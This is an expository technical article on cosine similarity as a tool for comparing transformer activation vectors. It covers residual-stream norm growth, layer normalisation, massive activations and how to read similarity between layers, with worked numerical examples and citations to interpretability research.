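# Cosine similarity for comparing neural network representations

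## What does cosine similarity compute?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, or ordered lists of numbers, point in the same direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from 1 when they point the same way, through 0 when they are at a right angle, to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Search engines have long used it to compare documents. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use it to compare the numbers a network produces while it processes an input. They may compare these numbers for the same input at two depths in the network, for two different prompts, or for one prompt before and after further training.

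### Where the vectors come from

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the activation vectors of many inputs into a representation matrix, which has one row for each of the N inputs and one column for each of the layer's D neurons.

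Large language models are mostly transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation vector for every token. A transformer layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running sum, which consists of the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all layers so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in schematic form:

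r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(r(ℓ)) + MLP(r(ℓ))

Here r(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ. Attn is the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Every layer adds to the same D numbers, so the seventeenth coordinates at layers 5 and 20 are two values of the same running total. This is why a cosine between vectors from two layers makes sense. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) also relies on this when it takes a direction from the activations at one layer and treats it as a direction of the whole stream.

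The schematic equation omits layer normalisation, an operation that brings the vector to a standard size before a sublayer uses it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it. For a vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_D, the i-th coordinate of the result is

LN(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

where μ is the mean of the D coordinates of x, σ is their standard deviation, and the gain g and bias b are numbers that the network learns. Current versions, such as the one in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), also add a tiny constant to the variance for numerical stability. Many models use a variant from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), RMSNorm for short. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) separates the subtraction of μ from the rescaling and points out that RMSNorm keeps only the rescaling.

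The unembedding comes after the last layer. The model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation vector is the token's score, or logit. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

### From the dot product to the cosine

That last multiplication is a dot product, and the cosine starts from the same operation. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_Dv_D. The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, ‖u‖ = √(u · u). The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference, ‖u − v‖. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms:

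cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The formula has no value when either vector is all zeros, since a zero vector has no direction.

Let u = (3, 4), v = (6, 8) and w = (4, 3). Their norms are 5, 10 and 5. The dot product of u and v is 18 + 32 = 50, so their cosine is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. The dot product of u and w is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Therefore v is closer to u than w is by cosine. Euclidean distance reverses this ranking, because the distance from u is 5 to v and √2 ≈ 1.41 to w.

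A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Expanding the square of the distance gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ (1 − cos(u, v))

The first term on the right measures the difference in length. The second depends on the angle and is weighted by the lengths. For u and v, the squared distance of 25 comes entirely from the difference in length. For u and w, the lengths are equal, so the squared distance of 2 comes entirely from the angle.

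If both vectors have norm 1, the first term vanishes and the weight becomes 2:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Rescaling u and w to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96. On unit vectors, a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures rank neighbours identically. Schubert (2021) argues in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that the cosine is Euclidean distance after normalisation, so the common claim that it handles high-dimensional data better is a myth. Choosing between them depends on whether the norms carry information that the comparison needs. The choice matters a good deal in a transformer, because norms tend to grow with depth.

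### Angles and true distances

Cosine values near 1 are easy to misread because cosine changes little at small angles. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, 0.9 to about 26 degrees, and 0.5 to 60 degrees. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared norm that lies along the direction of the other. At a cosine of 0.9, that share is 81%, and the remaining 19% is perpendicular to that direction.

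The angle itself, arccos(cos(u, v)), is called angular distance. Many software packages and papers use a simpler quantity, 1 − cos(u, v), and call it cosine distance, but it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, list what a true distance requires: it is never negative, it is zero only between an object and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance violates the last requirement, the triangle inequality. For example, if three vectors lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the third is 1, but the two steps through the second are about 0.29 each, or about 0.59 in total.

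For small angles, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2, so halving the angle cuts this value to about a quarter. Many small steps can therefore add up to less than the direct distance, which violates the triangle inequality. Squared Euclidean distance has the same defect. In Schubert's example, with points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the direct squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the two steps add up to 2. Taking the square root fixes this, since √(2 − 2 cos θ) is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the rescaled vectors. The angle itself also satisfies the triangle inequality. Both are true distances between directions but not between vectors, since u and v above are different vectors at angle zero.

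None of this affects a ranking of neighbours, which comes out the same under the cosine, the angle and 1 − cos. It does affect any argument that chains comparisons together. Schubert derives the tightest lower bound on a cosine from two others:

cos(x, y) ≥ cos(x, z) cos(z, y) − √((1 − cos²(x, z)) (1 − cos²(z, y)))

In a chain of vectors, high cosines between neighbours guarantee little about the cosine between the two ends. If x and z have a cosine of 0.9, and so do z and y, the cosine of x and y may be as low as 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A third step of the same size could lower the cosine between the ends to 0.22.

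### Correlation, and two ways to subtract a mean

The Pearson correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how far two variables rise and fall together, is the cosine between two vectors after the mean of each vector's coordinates has been subtracted from that vector. Van Dongen and Enright note that this follows directly from the two formulas. Correlation also has the same problem with the triangle inequality as cosine. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) proves that one minus the correlation violates the inequality and that the square root of that quantity satisfies it.

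Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean. Before applying gain and bias, it rescales each centred D-dimensional vector to have norm √D (ignoring the small constant added for numerical stability). The dot product of two such vectors, divided by D, is the Pearson correlation of the original vectors. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the same calculation gives their cosine similarity instead.

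Work on neural networks also uses a different subtraction, usually called centring, which is easy to confuse with the one in Pearson correlation. Centring averages the activation vectors over a set of inputs and subtracts this mean vector from each of them. In a representation matrix with inputs as rows, Pearson correlation between two inputs subtracts each row's mean from that row, while centring subtracts each column's mean from that column. If u, v and w are the activation vectors of three inputs, their mean vector is (4.33, 5) and the scores are as follows.

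| Measure | u and v | u and w |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.96 |
| Pearson correlation (each vector's own mean subtracted) | 1 | −1 |
| Cosine after centring (mean over the three inputs subtracted) | −0.91 | 0.72 |

The toy example exaggerates the effect of centring, because a Pearson correlation over two coordinates can only be 1 or −1, and three inputs are too few for a stable mean. For vectors with several thousand coordinates that average close to zero, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are nearly equal. Centring over inputs can still change the score a lot, because activation vectors from unrelated inputs often share a large common component.

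Papers do not always make clear which mean they subtract. Klabunde and colleagues store inputs as rows, so centring the columns removes the mean over inputs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) stores neurons as rows and inputs as columns but also subtracts the mean from each column, which, read literally, removes each input's mean over neurons. Anyone reproducing a result therefore needs to check whether the rows are inputs or neurons before copying the instruction.

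Psychologists were using the uncentred formula decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. In factor analysis, which explains answers to many test items by a few underlying factors, each factor has a vector of loadings, one number per item. In 1948, Cyril Burt proposed the cosine between two such vectors as a measure of whether two studies had found the same factor. He called it the unadjusted correlation, and Ledyard Tucker later named it the congruence coefficient (Abdi, 2022). In *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020) report that proposed cut-offs for a high value range from 0.80 to 0.95 and are mostly rules of thumb. They also repeat a 1964 warning that used the example of a vector with only positive entries whose coefficient with any reordering of itself is at least 0.67.

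### What changes the cosine and what does not

A measure is invariant to a change in the data if the change does not affect the measure's value. Cosine similarity has two invariances that matter here.

- **Positive rescaling of either vector.** Multiplying u by 10 multiplies both the dot product and ‖u‖ by 10, and the factor cancels. Each vector may have its own factor. A negative factor flips the sign of the score.
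- **One rotation or reflection applied to both vectors.** If Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity, then (Qu) · (Qw) = uᵀQᵀQw = u · w, and the norms stay the same for the same reason. Reordering the coordinates of both vectors in the same way is a special case.

The second property suits the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that, ignoring layer normalisation, rotating the whole stream and every weight matrix that interacts with it would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates are therefore somewhat arbitrary, and a comparison within one model should not depend on them.

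Other changes do alter the score:

- **Rotating one vector alone.** Turn u by 90 degrees and it becomes (−4, 3). Its cosine with the original u drops from 1 to 0.
- **Shifting both vectors.** Adding (10, 10) to u and to w raises their cosine from 0.96 to 0.997. Subtracting (3.5, 3.5) from both takes it to −1.
- **Stretching some directions more than others.** The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Triple the first coordinate of each and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8.

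Klabunde and colleagues define invariance more strictly, for measures that compare two whole representation matrices. The score must stay the same even when each matrix undergoes a different transformation from a given family. Row-by-row cosine similarity is invariant to rescaling in this sense but not to rotation, because rotating the matrices preserves the score only if both undergo the same rotation.

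### Two vectors or two sets of vectors

Because of this failure, we need to distinguish two tasks that are both called comparing representations. In the first, the two vectors share coordinates, so the cosine applies directly. The vectors may come from two layers of one residual stream, two prompts at one layer, or a model and a fine-tuned copy of it, provided that fine-tuning has not rearranged the coordinates.

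In the second case, the two sets of vectors come from different networks, and there is no reason to think that neurons in the same position correspond. The networks may not even have the same number of neurons, in which case the dot product is undefined. If they do, the formula will still return a value, but a low one could mean only that the second network represents the same information in a rotated form. One remedy in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues is aligned cosine similarity. It first finds the rotation or reflection that brings one representation matrix as close as possible to the other, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each input and averages the results. Researchers have used it to compare embeddings of individual words over time.

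The more common remedy is to compare the structure of each set as a whole. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) does this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA still involves a cosine. It builds a Gram matrix for each network, which is a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the CKA score as essentially a measure of the angle between the two tables. Both tables have one row and one column per input, regardless of how many neurons each network has.

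## Why ignore the length of an activation vector across layers?

Vectors in a transformer's residual stream usually get longer in later layers. Layers 10 and 30 use the same coordinates, so vectors from them can be compared by Euclidean distance, but the added length increases that distance even when the direction hasn't changed. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only direction.

### How norms grow with depth

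In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the norm of a typical token's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) gives a mean norm of 25.9 at the input of layer 2 and 131.9 at the input of layer 28, or growth of about 6.5% per layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) also shows rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. However, norms fall again in the late layers of some GPT-Neo and Pythia models.

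Activation vectors tend to get longer across a transformer's layers because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalised original. Csordás and colleagues point out that, at the start of training, every sublayer's output has the same expected norm because its input always has the same size. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared norms add. If the embedding and all updates have equal norm, the stream after n updates is √(n+1) times as long as the embedding.

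This kind of growth slows down, from 41% at the first update to 1% at the 48th. Steady growth of 4.5% requires updates that grow with the stream, because a perpendicular update must have about 30% of the stream's norm to lengthen it by 4.5%. The later layers of GPT-2 XL produce such updates. When researchers fed random vectors of standard size to its MLPs, the outputs got larger with depth between layers 30 and 43, so at least part of the growth comes from the learned weights. One proposed reason is that a sublayer can write new content at a larger size more easily than it can erase old content, since its normalised input doesn't indicate how large a vector it would have to subtract.

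Csordás and colleagues argue that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages later layers from compensating for the longer residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the sublayer outputs do seem to grow more slowly than the stream itself. Weight decay therefore helps explain why later updates don't keep up with the stream's length, though the growth itself comes from adding those updates to the stream. Developers often exempt layer normalisation gains from weight decay, so the penalty doesn't limit all of a layer's parameters.

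At GPT-2 XL's rate of norm growth, a vector that kept exactly the same direction from layer 10 to layer 30 would become 2.41 times as long. If its norm at layer 10 is 1, the Euclidean distance between the two versions is 1.41, the same as between two perpendicular vectors of norm 1 at layer 10. Distances within a layer grow too. Two vectors with norm 1 at layer 10 and a constant 60-degree angle between them are 1 apart at layer 10 and 2.41 apart at layer 30. A plot of Euclidean distance against depth would therefore mostly show the growth in norm.

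### What the next sublayer reads

The main argument for the cosine is that the network itself discards length before each sublayer. Multiply an activation vector h by a positive number α. Its coordinate mean becomes αμ and its standard deviation ασ, so layer normalisation computes (αhᵢ − αμ) / (ασ), and α cancels. For RMSNorm the cancellation is visible in the formula that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, use, with the gain left out:

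RMSNorm(h) = √D · h / ‖h‖

Normalisation keeps only the direction of h, apart from the effect of the small stabilising constant on very short vectors. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes attention in models with this normalisation as depending primarily on direction rather than raw norm. The same holds at the output, where a final normalisation precedes the unembedding. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of a token with unembedding vector u is √D ‖u‖ cos(h, u), with the gain folded into u, so it does not depend on the length of h.

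*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) extends this argument by constructing a second network that computes the same function, but whose residual stream at each layer is the original multiplied by any positive factor chosen for that layer. The construction rescales the embedding and each block's output weights, then multiplies the block's whole output, including the part carried over from before, by the ratio of successive factors. The cosine between two layers is the same in both networks, but the Euclidean distance can take almost any value. As acknowledged in the paper, if the factors differ between layers, the second network has a different architecture, because the carried-over part needs a multiplier that an ordinary transformer lacks. Within the ordinary architecture, the factor can be chosen freely only if it is the same for all layers.

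Measurements fit the idea that proportions matter more than absolute sizes. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds*, the norm of the mean activation vector grows from 8.7 to 51.1 across layers where the typical norm grows fivefold, while the mean vector's share of the residual stream stays between 0.33 and 0.44.

### Where the argument stops

Normalization discards the length of h, and the learned gain then changes its direction somewhat by scaling some coordinates more than others. Sun and colleagues absorb the gain into the next weight matrix, which leaves the network's output unchanged but only moves the scaling one step later. To compare vectors as a particular sublayer receives them, a researcher should apply that sublayer's gain before computing the cosine. Each layer has its own gain, so there is no single right choice when comparing vectors across layers.

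LayerNorm's mean subtraction also changes the vector's direction, but only slightly when its thousands of coordinates average close to zero. By default, the analysis library TransformerLens rewrites a LayerNorm model's weights so that the residual stream has a mean of exactly zero and the outputs stay the same. Raw cosines measured in TransformerLens may therefore differ slightly from those measured in the original model.

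The argument fails for activations that no normalisation follows, most commonly the hidden units of an MLP. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the MLP's output as a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i and vᵢ is its vector of output weights. Doubling every aᵢ doubles what the MLP adds to the residual stream, so two hidden-unit vectors with a cosine of 1 can have quite different effects. Shafran and colleagues still use the cosine to match such vectors against learned features, because it lets them compare methods with different scales.

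### What length still does

Even in the residual stream, a vector's length affects how far an update turns it, because the update is added before normalisation. A perpendicular update of norm 10 turns a vector of norm 25.9 by 21 degrees and a vector of norm 131.9 by 4 degrees. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) applies this to tokens as well as layers. A token with a longer vector turns less under a given update, although the sublayer computed the update without access to that length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this as a defect. According to the paper, training tunes the size of a layer's updates to the typical norm at that layer, so a token with an unusual norm turns more or less than suits the layer's weights.

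The length of the residual stream also affects steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the stream while the model runs to push its behaviour in some direction. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the stream and as long as the stream at layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Adding it at layer 10 turns the stream by 45 degrees. Adding the same vector at layer 30 turns the stream by about 22 degrees, and at layer 40 by 15. Unless the steering vector is scaled to the local norm, steering may appear weaker in late layers only because the stream is longer there.

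Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the effects of changing a vector's direction and changing its length in Pythia-410M, a small LayerNorm model with 24 layers. They moved every token's vector by a set Euclidean distance at each of layers 8 to 15, either by rotating it in a random direction or by stretching or shrinking it. Vectors in those layers typically had norms of 15 to 25. A displacement of 1 raised the model's next-token prediction loss by 0.368 when it changed direction and by 0.009 when it changed length. The ratio between the two effects was smaller at a displacement of 5, where the loss rose by 3.76 and 0.70 respectively.

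On grammar the order reversed, and length changes did more damage than rotations. Before any change, the model preferred the correct verb form in 89.5% of sentence pairs such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs". Accuracy fell to 69.1% after length changes of size 5, but only to 87.9% after rotations of the same size. For a vector of norm 20, that rotation lowers the cosine with the original to 0.97, while the length change leaves it at exactly 1. Cosine similarity at the point of intervention would therefore have missed the length change, even though it affected agreement far more than the rotation did. Every later component normalises the residual stream before using it, so the length change can only have acted by altering how much subsequent updates count in the sum. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two Pythia models, 200 sentence pairs and five random seeds. Vardhan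 and Teja also found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, so the grammar result may not carry over to them.

A vector's length also affects training. The longer the vector, the less a small change alters its direction, so the normalisation step passes a smaller gradient back to it.

The length of a token's vector partly reflects how common the token is. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count in a large text corpus and the variance of its embedding's coordinates, so rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. It also cites a 2023 result by Oyama and colleagues that the norm of a word embedding encodes information gain, roughly how informative the word is about its context. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* builds on that result to interpret a token's magnitude as confidence. Cosine similarity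 discards the information in the length. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the detokenization study could still extract token counts after layer normalisation had equalised the norms, so the direction must also contain some information about frequency.

### Massive activations

Most tokens' norms grow steadily across layers, but a few jump early, stay roughly flat and then drop near the end. Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of these tokens, often several orders of magnitude above the usual scale. One or two early blocks write these values into the stream, the middle blocks hardly change them, and a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing matching values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks if attention and MLP count separately, the values appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks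 70 and 72. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that their size stays similar through the middle of the network.

Massive activations occur most often at the first token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also lists punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the" and "of" among the tokens that receive unusually high attention, and links these to earlier observations of massive activations. It adds that in a model where each token can attend only to earlier ones, the first token's vectors do not depend on the text that follows. Two prompts that open with the same start-of-text marker therefore have identical vectors at that position, so their cosine similarity there is 1 at every layer.

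Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured residual-stream vectors in Pythia-410M on passages of 512 tokens. The largest coordinate was 17,536, in a first token at layer 8 (378 in a version of the model with gated attention). Averaged over 512 tokens, that coordinate alone still contributes about 34 to the passage's mean vector, more than the entire norm of a typical token in Vardhan and Teja's measurements. The cosine between two such means would largely compare first tokens. Dropping the first token removes the largest contribution but misses massive activations elsewhere in the text. Scaling each token's vector to norm 1 before averaging limits the influence of all of them.

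### How much is lost within one layer

The best evidence that cosine similarity loses little by ignoring length comes from Guda (2026), *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*. In seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the standard deviation of the norms at a layer was only 2.3% to 3.6% of their mean, so cosine and Euclidean distance are nearly equivalent. For two vectors with norms 1 and 1.03 and a cosine of 0.9, the difference in length accounts for less than half a percent of the squared distance.

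Those figures come from the final token of 40 prompts that shared most of their wording. Each prompt was a short question with an instruction to answer in one word, and the examples Guda prints end with "Final answer:". Norms should vary little at the same final token after such similar text. The figures don't show how much norms differ between rare and common words, or between the first token and the fiftieth. Guda acknowledges massive activations but argues that they add little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs. That argument is reasonable for one position across prompts, but it doesn't apply when a comparison mixes positions.

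Guda also intervened on the more than 99% of dimensions that remain after removing the predicted token's unembedding direction and the directions along which prompts differ most. Scrambling the coordinates there while preserving the norm shifted the output distribution by 2.85 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Halving the same component shifted it by 0.05 nats. Direction clearly matters more here, but the comparison is uneven because scrambling moves a vector almost three times as far as halving does. Vardhan and Teja's test is fairer because it matches the size of the displacements, and there too direction had the larger effect on prediction loss.

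When comparing activations from the same layer and position in similar prompts, a researcher loses almost nothing by ignoring length. Norms vary a great deal between layers, and the reason for ignoring length there is that much of this variation reflects how many layers the activation has passed through. The case for ignoring length is weakest for comparisons across token positions and for averages over whole texts.

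### Cosine or projection?

Many studies compare activation vectors with a fixed direction, such as one that separates true statements from false ones. If d is a direction of unit length, the projection of an activation vector h onto it is h · d = ‖h‖ cos(h, d). Unlike the cosine, the projection depends on the length of h, so the two can change differently across layers. With the norms of 25.9 and 131.9 from above, a constant cosine of 0.2 gives a projection that rises from 5.2 to 26.4. A constant projection of 10 gives a cosine that falls from 0.39 to 0.08.

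The projection of the residual stream h onto a direction d is the sum of the projections of the embedding and of every layer's output, so a researcher can trace how much each layer wrote along d. Cosines don't add in this way. But when a sublayer normalises its input with RMSNorm, the component along d before the gain is √D cos(h, d), regardless of the length of h. Cosine is therefore the better measure of how prominent d is in the sublayer's input.

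*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks the effective rank of token vectors, roughly the number of dimensions they spread over, through the layers of several models. It compares results with and without normalising the vectors' lengths. The rank usually dips somewhere in the middle layers and then recovers. Without length normalisation, the dip appeared in 99.97% of 19,880 prompt–model combinations, and the mean recovery was 23.2. After the centred token vectors were scaled to equal length, the figures were 91.3% and 15.9. The dip was therefore fairly robust to normalisation, while the size of the recovery depended on it much more, though according to the paper the raw units may not match between versions.

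Reporting the ratio of the two norms beside each cosine adds only one number per comparison, and it lets a reader calculate the distance between the vectors relative to either norm. For comparisons across layers, a useful report also gives the median and spread of the norms at each layer, and lists first tokens and other massive activations separately.

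## What does the cosine between two layers of one model show?

The cosine between a token's activation vectors at consecutive layers is usually high, whatever the layer computes, because the residual stream carries most of the vector from one layer to the next. The cosine depends mainly on the size of the layer's output relative to the stream, and a short calculation gives its expected value.

### Why the coordinates line up

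In Llama 3.1 8B, individual coordinates of the residual stream keep much of their value from one sublayer to the next, which is expected because the stream is a running sum. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, took the last token of 1,000 text passages and correlated each of the 4,096 coordinates with itself one sublayer later. The correlations already exceeded 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose with depth, as did the cosine between successive vectors. Most coordinates also kept their sign. Attention sublayers changed the vector less than MLP sublayers did.

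In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) use the same property to argue that a plain cosine is enough for comparing the layers of one transformer. They trained DeiT-S, a small image classifier with 12 layers and 384-dimensional vectors, on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. For each image, they took the vector of the token the model uses to predict the label, and centred these vectors at each layer. They then averaged the cosine between each layer's vector and the last layer's over the training images. The average rose with depth, and so did the CKA score between the same layers.

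A rotation between layers should lower the cosine but leave CKA unchanged, so Jiang and colleagues conclude from the match between their curves that there is little or no rotation. That both curves rise is a fairly loose test, since some rotation in the early layers could lower the cosine curve without changing its overall shape. The centring strengthens the result because it rules out that the cosines are high only because all images share a common component.

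As a control, they compared multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, with and without skip connections (the additions that carry a layer's input past it). The cosines should differ between the two. Without skip connections, one can shuffle the units of a single layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, which leaves the output the same but completely changes the cosine between that layer and its neighbours. With skip connections, the same shuffle would make the network add shuffled coordinates to unshuffled ones, so all the layers have to share one ordering.

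The cosines between all pairs of layers followed different patterns on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the early layers changed the vector a lot, and the later layers' vectors were highly similar to one another. On ImageNet, similarity fell quickly as the distance between layers grew, and the vectors of distant layers were almost perpendicular. Nearly all the average cosines were zero or above.

### What one update does to the cosine

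Let h be the stream before a layer and e the vector that the layer adds, and let r be the norm of e divided by the norm of h. Suppose e is perpendicular to h. Then h · (h + e) = ‖h‖², and by Pythagoras the new norm is ‖h‖√(1 + r²). Dividing one by the other gives

cos(h, h + e) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each adds an update perpendicular to everything before it, with a norm 0.3 times the current one (r = 0.3). The cosine between adjacent layers is then about 0.958. These cosines multiply, so the cosine between the vector entering the first layer and the one leaving the last is 0.958 to the 80th power, or about 0.03. High cosines between adjacent layers therefore don't show that the first and last vectors are similar.

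A network can retain the first vector even when the cosine is 0.03. In this example, the sum still contains all of it at its original length, plus other vectors that together are about 31 times as long. A later layer could still read it, although the normalisation before that layer would shrink it along with the rest.

The factor √(1 + r²) is also the growth in norm from one layer to the next, so under the perpendicular assumption the cosine between adjacent layers is exactly one divided by the norm growth. GPT-2 XL's growth of 4.5% per layer corresponds to a cosine of 0.957. The cosine discards the lengths of the two vectors, but it still reflects norm growth because the update that lengthens the stream also turns it. A plot of adjacent-layer cosines against depth may therefore show little more than the reciprocal of norm growth.

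| Size of the update relative to the stream (r) | Cosine before and after | Angle | Norm after ÷ norm before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 16.7° | 1.044 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 71.6° | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 84.3° | 10.05 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 88.1° | 30.02 |

The cosine is most sensitive to changes in the update's size when the update's norm is about 0.7 times the stream's (r ≈ 0.7), and less sensitive when the update is much smaller or larger. Tripling r from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the cosine by less than 0.04, and tripling it from 10 to 30 lowers the cosine by only 0.07. Values as large as 10 or 30 arise when a comparison spans many layers, because e is then the sum of everything the model added in between.

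Real updates need not be perpendicular to the stream. If a is the cosine between e and h, the general formula is

cos(h, h + e) = (1 + ra) / √(1 + 2ra + r²)

With r = 0.3 again, the cosine is 0.954 for an update that partly opposes the stream (a = −0.3), 0.958 for a perpendicular one, and 0.967 for one that partly reinforces the stream (a = 0.3). No update of this size can produce a cosine below 0.954. So the cosine between adjacent layers hardly distinguishes a layer that cancels part of the stream from one that amplifies it. The norms do distinguish them, because the stream shrinks by 4.6% in the first case and grows by 4.4% in the second and 12.7% in the third.

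The cosine and the ratio of norms together determine how much the layers between two points wrote along the earlier vector, without any assumption about angles. Let h_m and h_n be the residual stream vectors at an earlier layer m and a later layer n, and let ρ be the norm of h_n divided by the norm of h_m. Then ρ · cos(h_m, h_n) − 1 is the net amount written along h_m, as a fraction of its length. Between layers 10 and 30 of GPT-2 XL, ρ is about 2.41, so updates perpendicular to h_m would give a cosine of 0.41. A measured cosine of 0.7 would mean that those twenty layers added another 69% of the layer-10 vector to the stream, while 0.3 would mean that they removed 28% of it.

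### Do layers write in new directions?

At the start of training, the perpendicular assumption is close to correct for layers with independent weights. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the increments that successive 12-layer stacks add to the residual stream of an untrained transformer. The increments were nearly orthogonal in a model made of 64 independent stacks. In a looped model, which runs one stack 64 times, they were all positively correlated because the same weights produced increments in similar directions. The norm of the residual stream therefore grows in proportion to the number of loops, compared with the square root of depth when layers are independent.

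Jiang and colleagues start from nearly the opposite picture to explain why similarity rises as layers get closer. They assume that training with weight decay has taught the transformer to move each input's vector along a geodesic, which in their proof is a straight line from the first layer to the last:

h(x) = (1 − x) h(0) + x h(1)

Here x is depth as a fraction of the whole network. The angle to the end point shrinks at every step along such a line. The proof assumes that both end points have norm 1, which doesn't fit streams that grow severalfold. This matters little because a vector moving along any straight line that misses the origin turns steadily towards the end point.

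It is harder to accept that the path is straight. If the layers moved along a straight line in equal steps, every layer would add the same vector. Fernando and Guitchounts found a curved path in Llama 3.1 8B after reducing the residual stream to a few dimensions. Llama is a language model, not an image classifier, but Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that a practical network may not follow the geodesic precisely and that some inputs may break the pattern.

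Similarity also fades with distance between layers when the layers' updates are perpendicular. The cosine between an earlier and a later layer is then the ratio of the earlier layer's norm to the later one's, which rises towards 1 as the layers get closer. We therefore cannot use a heat map with this pattern to distinguish a model whose layers all add the same vector from one whose layers all add something new.

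Trained language models seem to fall in between. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) summarise the similarity between all pairs of layers in one number, the effective depth. It works out as one divided by the average similarity over all pairs, including each layer with itself. It equals the number of layers if different layers have similarity 0, and 1 if all layers are the same. The paper uses CKA as the similarity and reports that the cosine gives a nearly identical profile.

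If every layer adds an equally large update that is unrelated to all the others, the effective depth is 2L / (L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers L. A low effective depth therefore doesn't by itself show that a model wastes its layers. Gahtan and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues that adjacent layers have a similarity above 0.99 after the best rotation, and that this similarity drops substantially when the part carried over from the previous layer is removed.

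Fifteen of the sixteen models measured, with 70 million to 27 billion parameters, fell 20% to 44% below that reference. In a 32-layer model, a gap of 40% means an average similarity of about 0.86, where unrelated updates would give 0.52. Correlations between the updates accounted for most of the gap. Neither the embedding carried along from the start nor differences in the size of updates explained it. Layers therefore repeat or reinforce one another to some extent, but an average cannot show which layers do so or whether the model could do without them.

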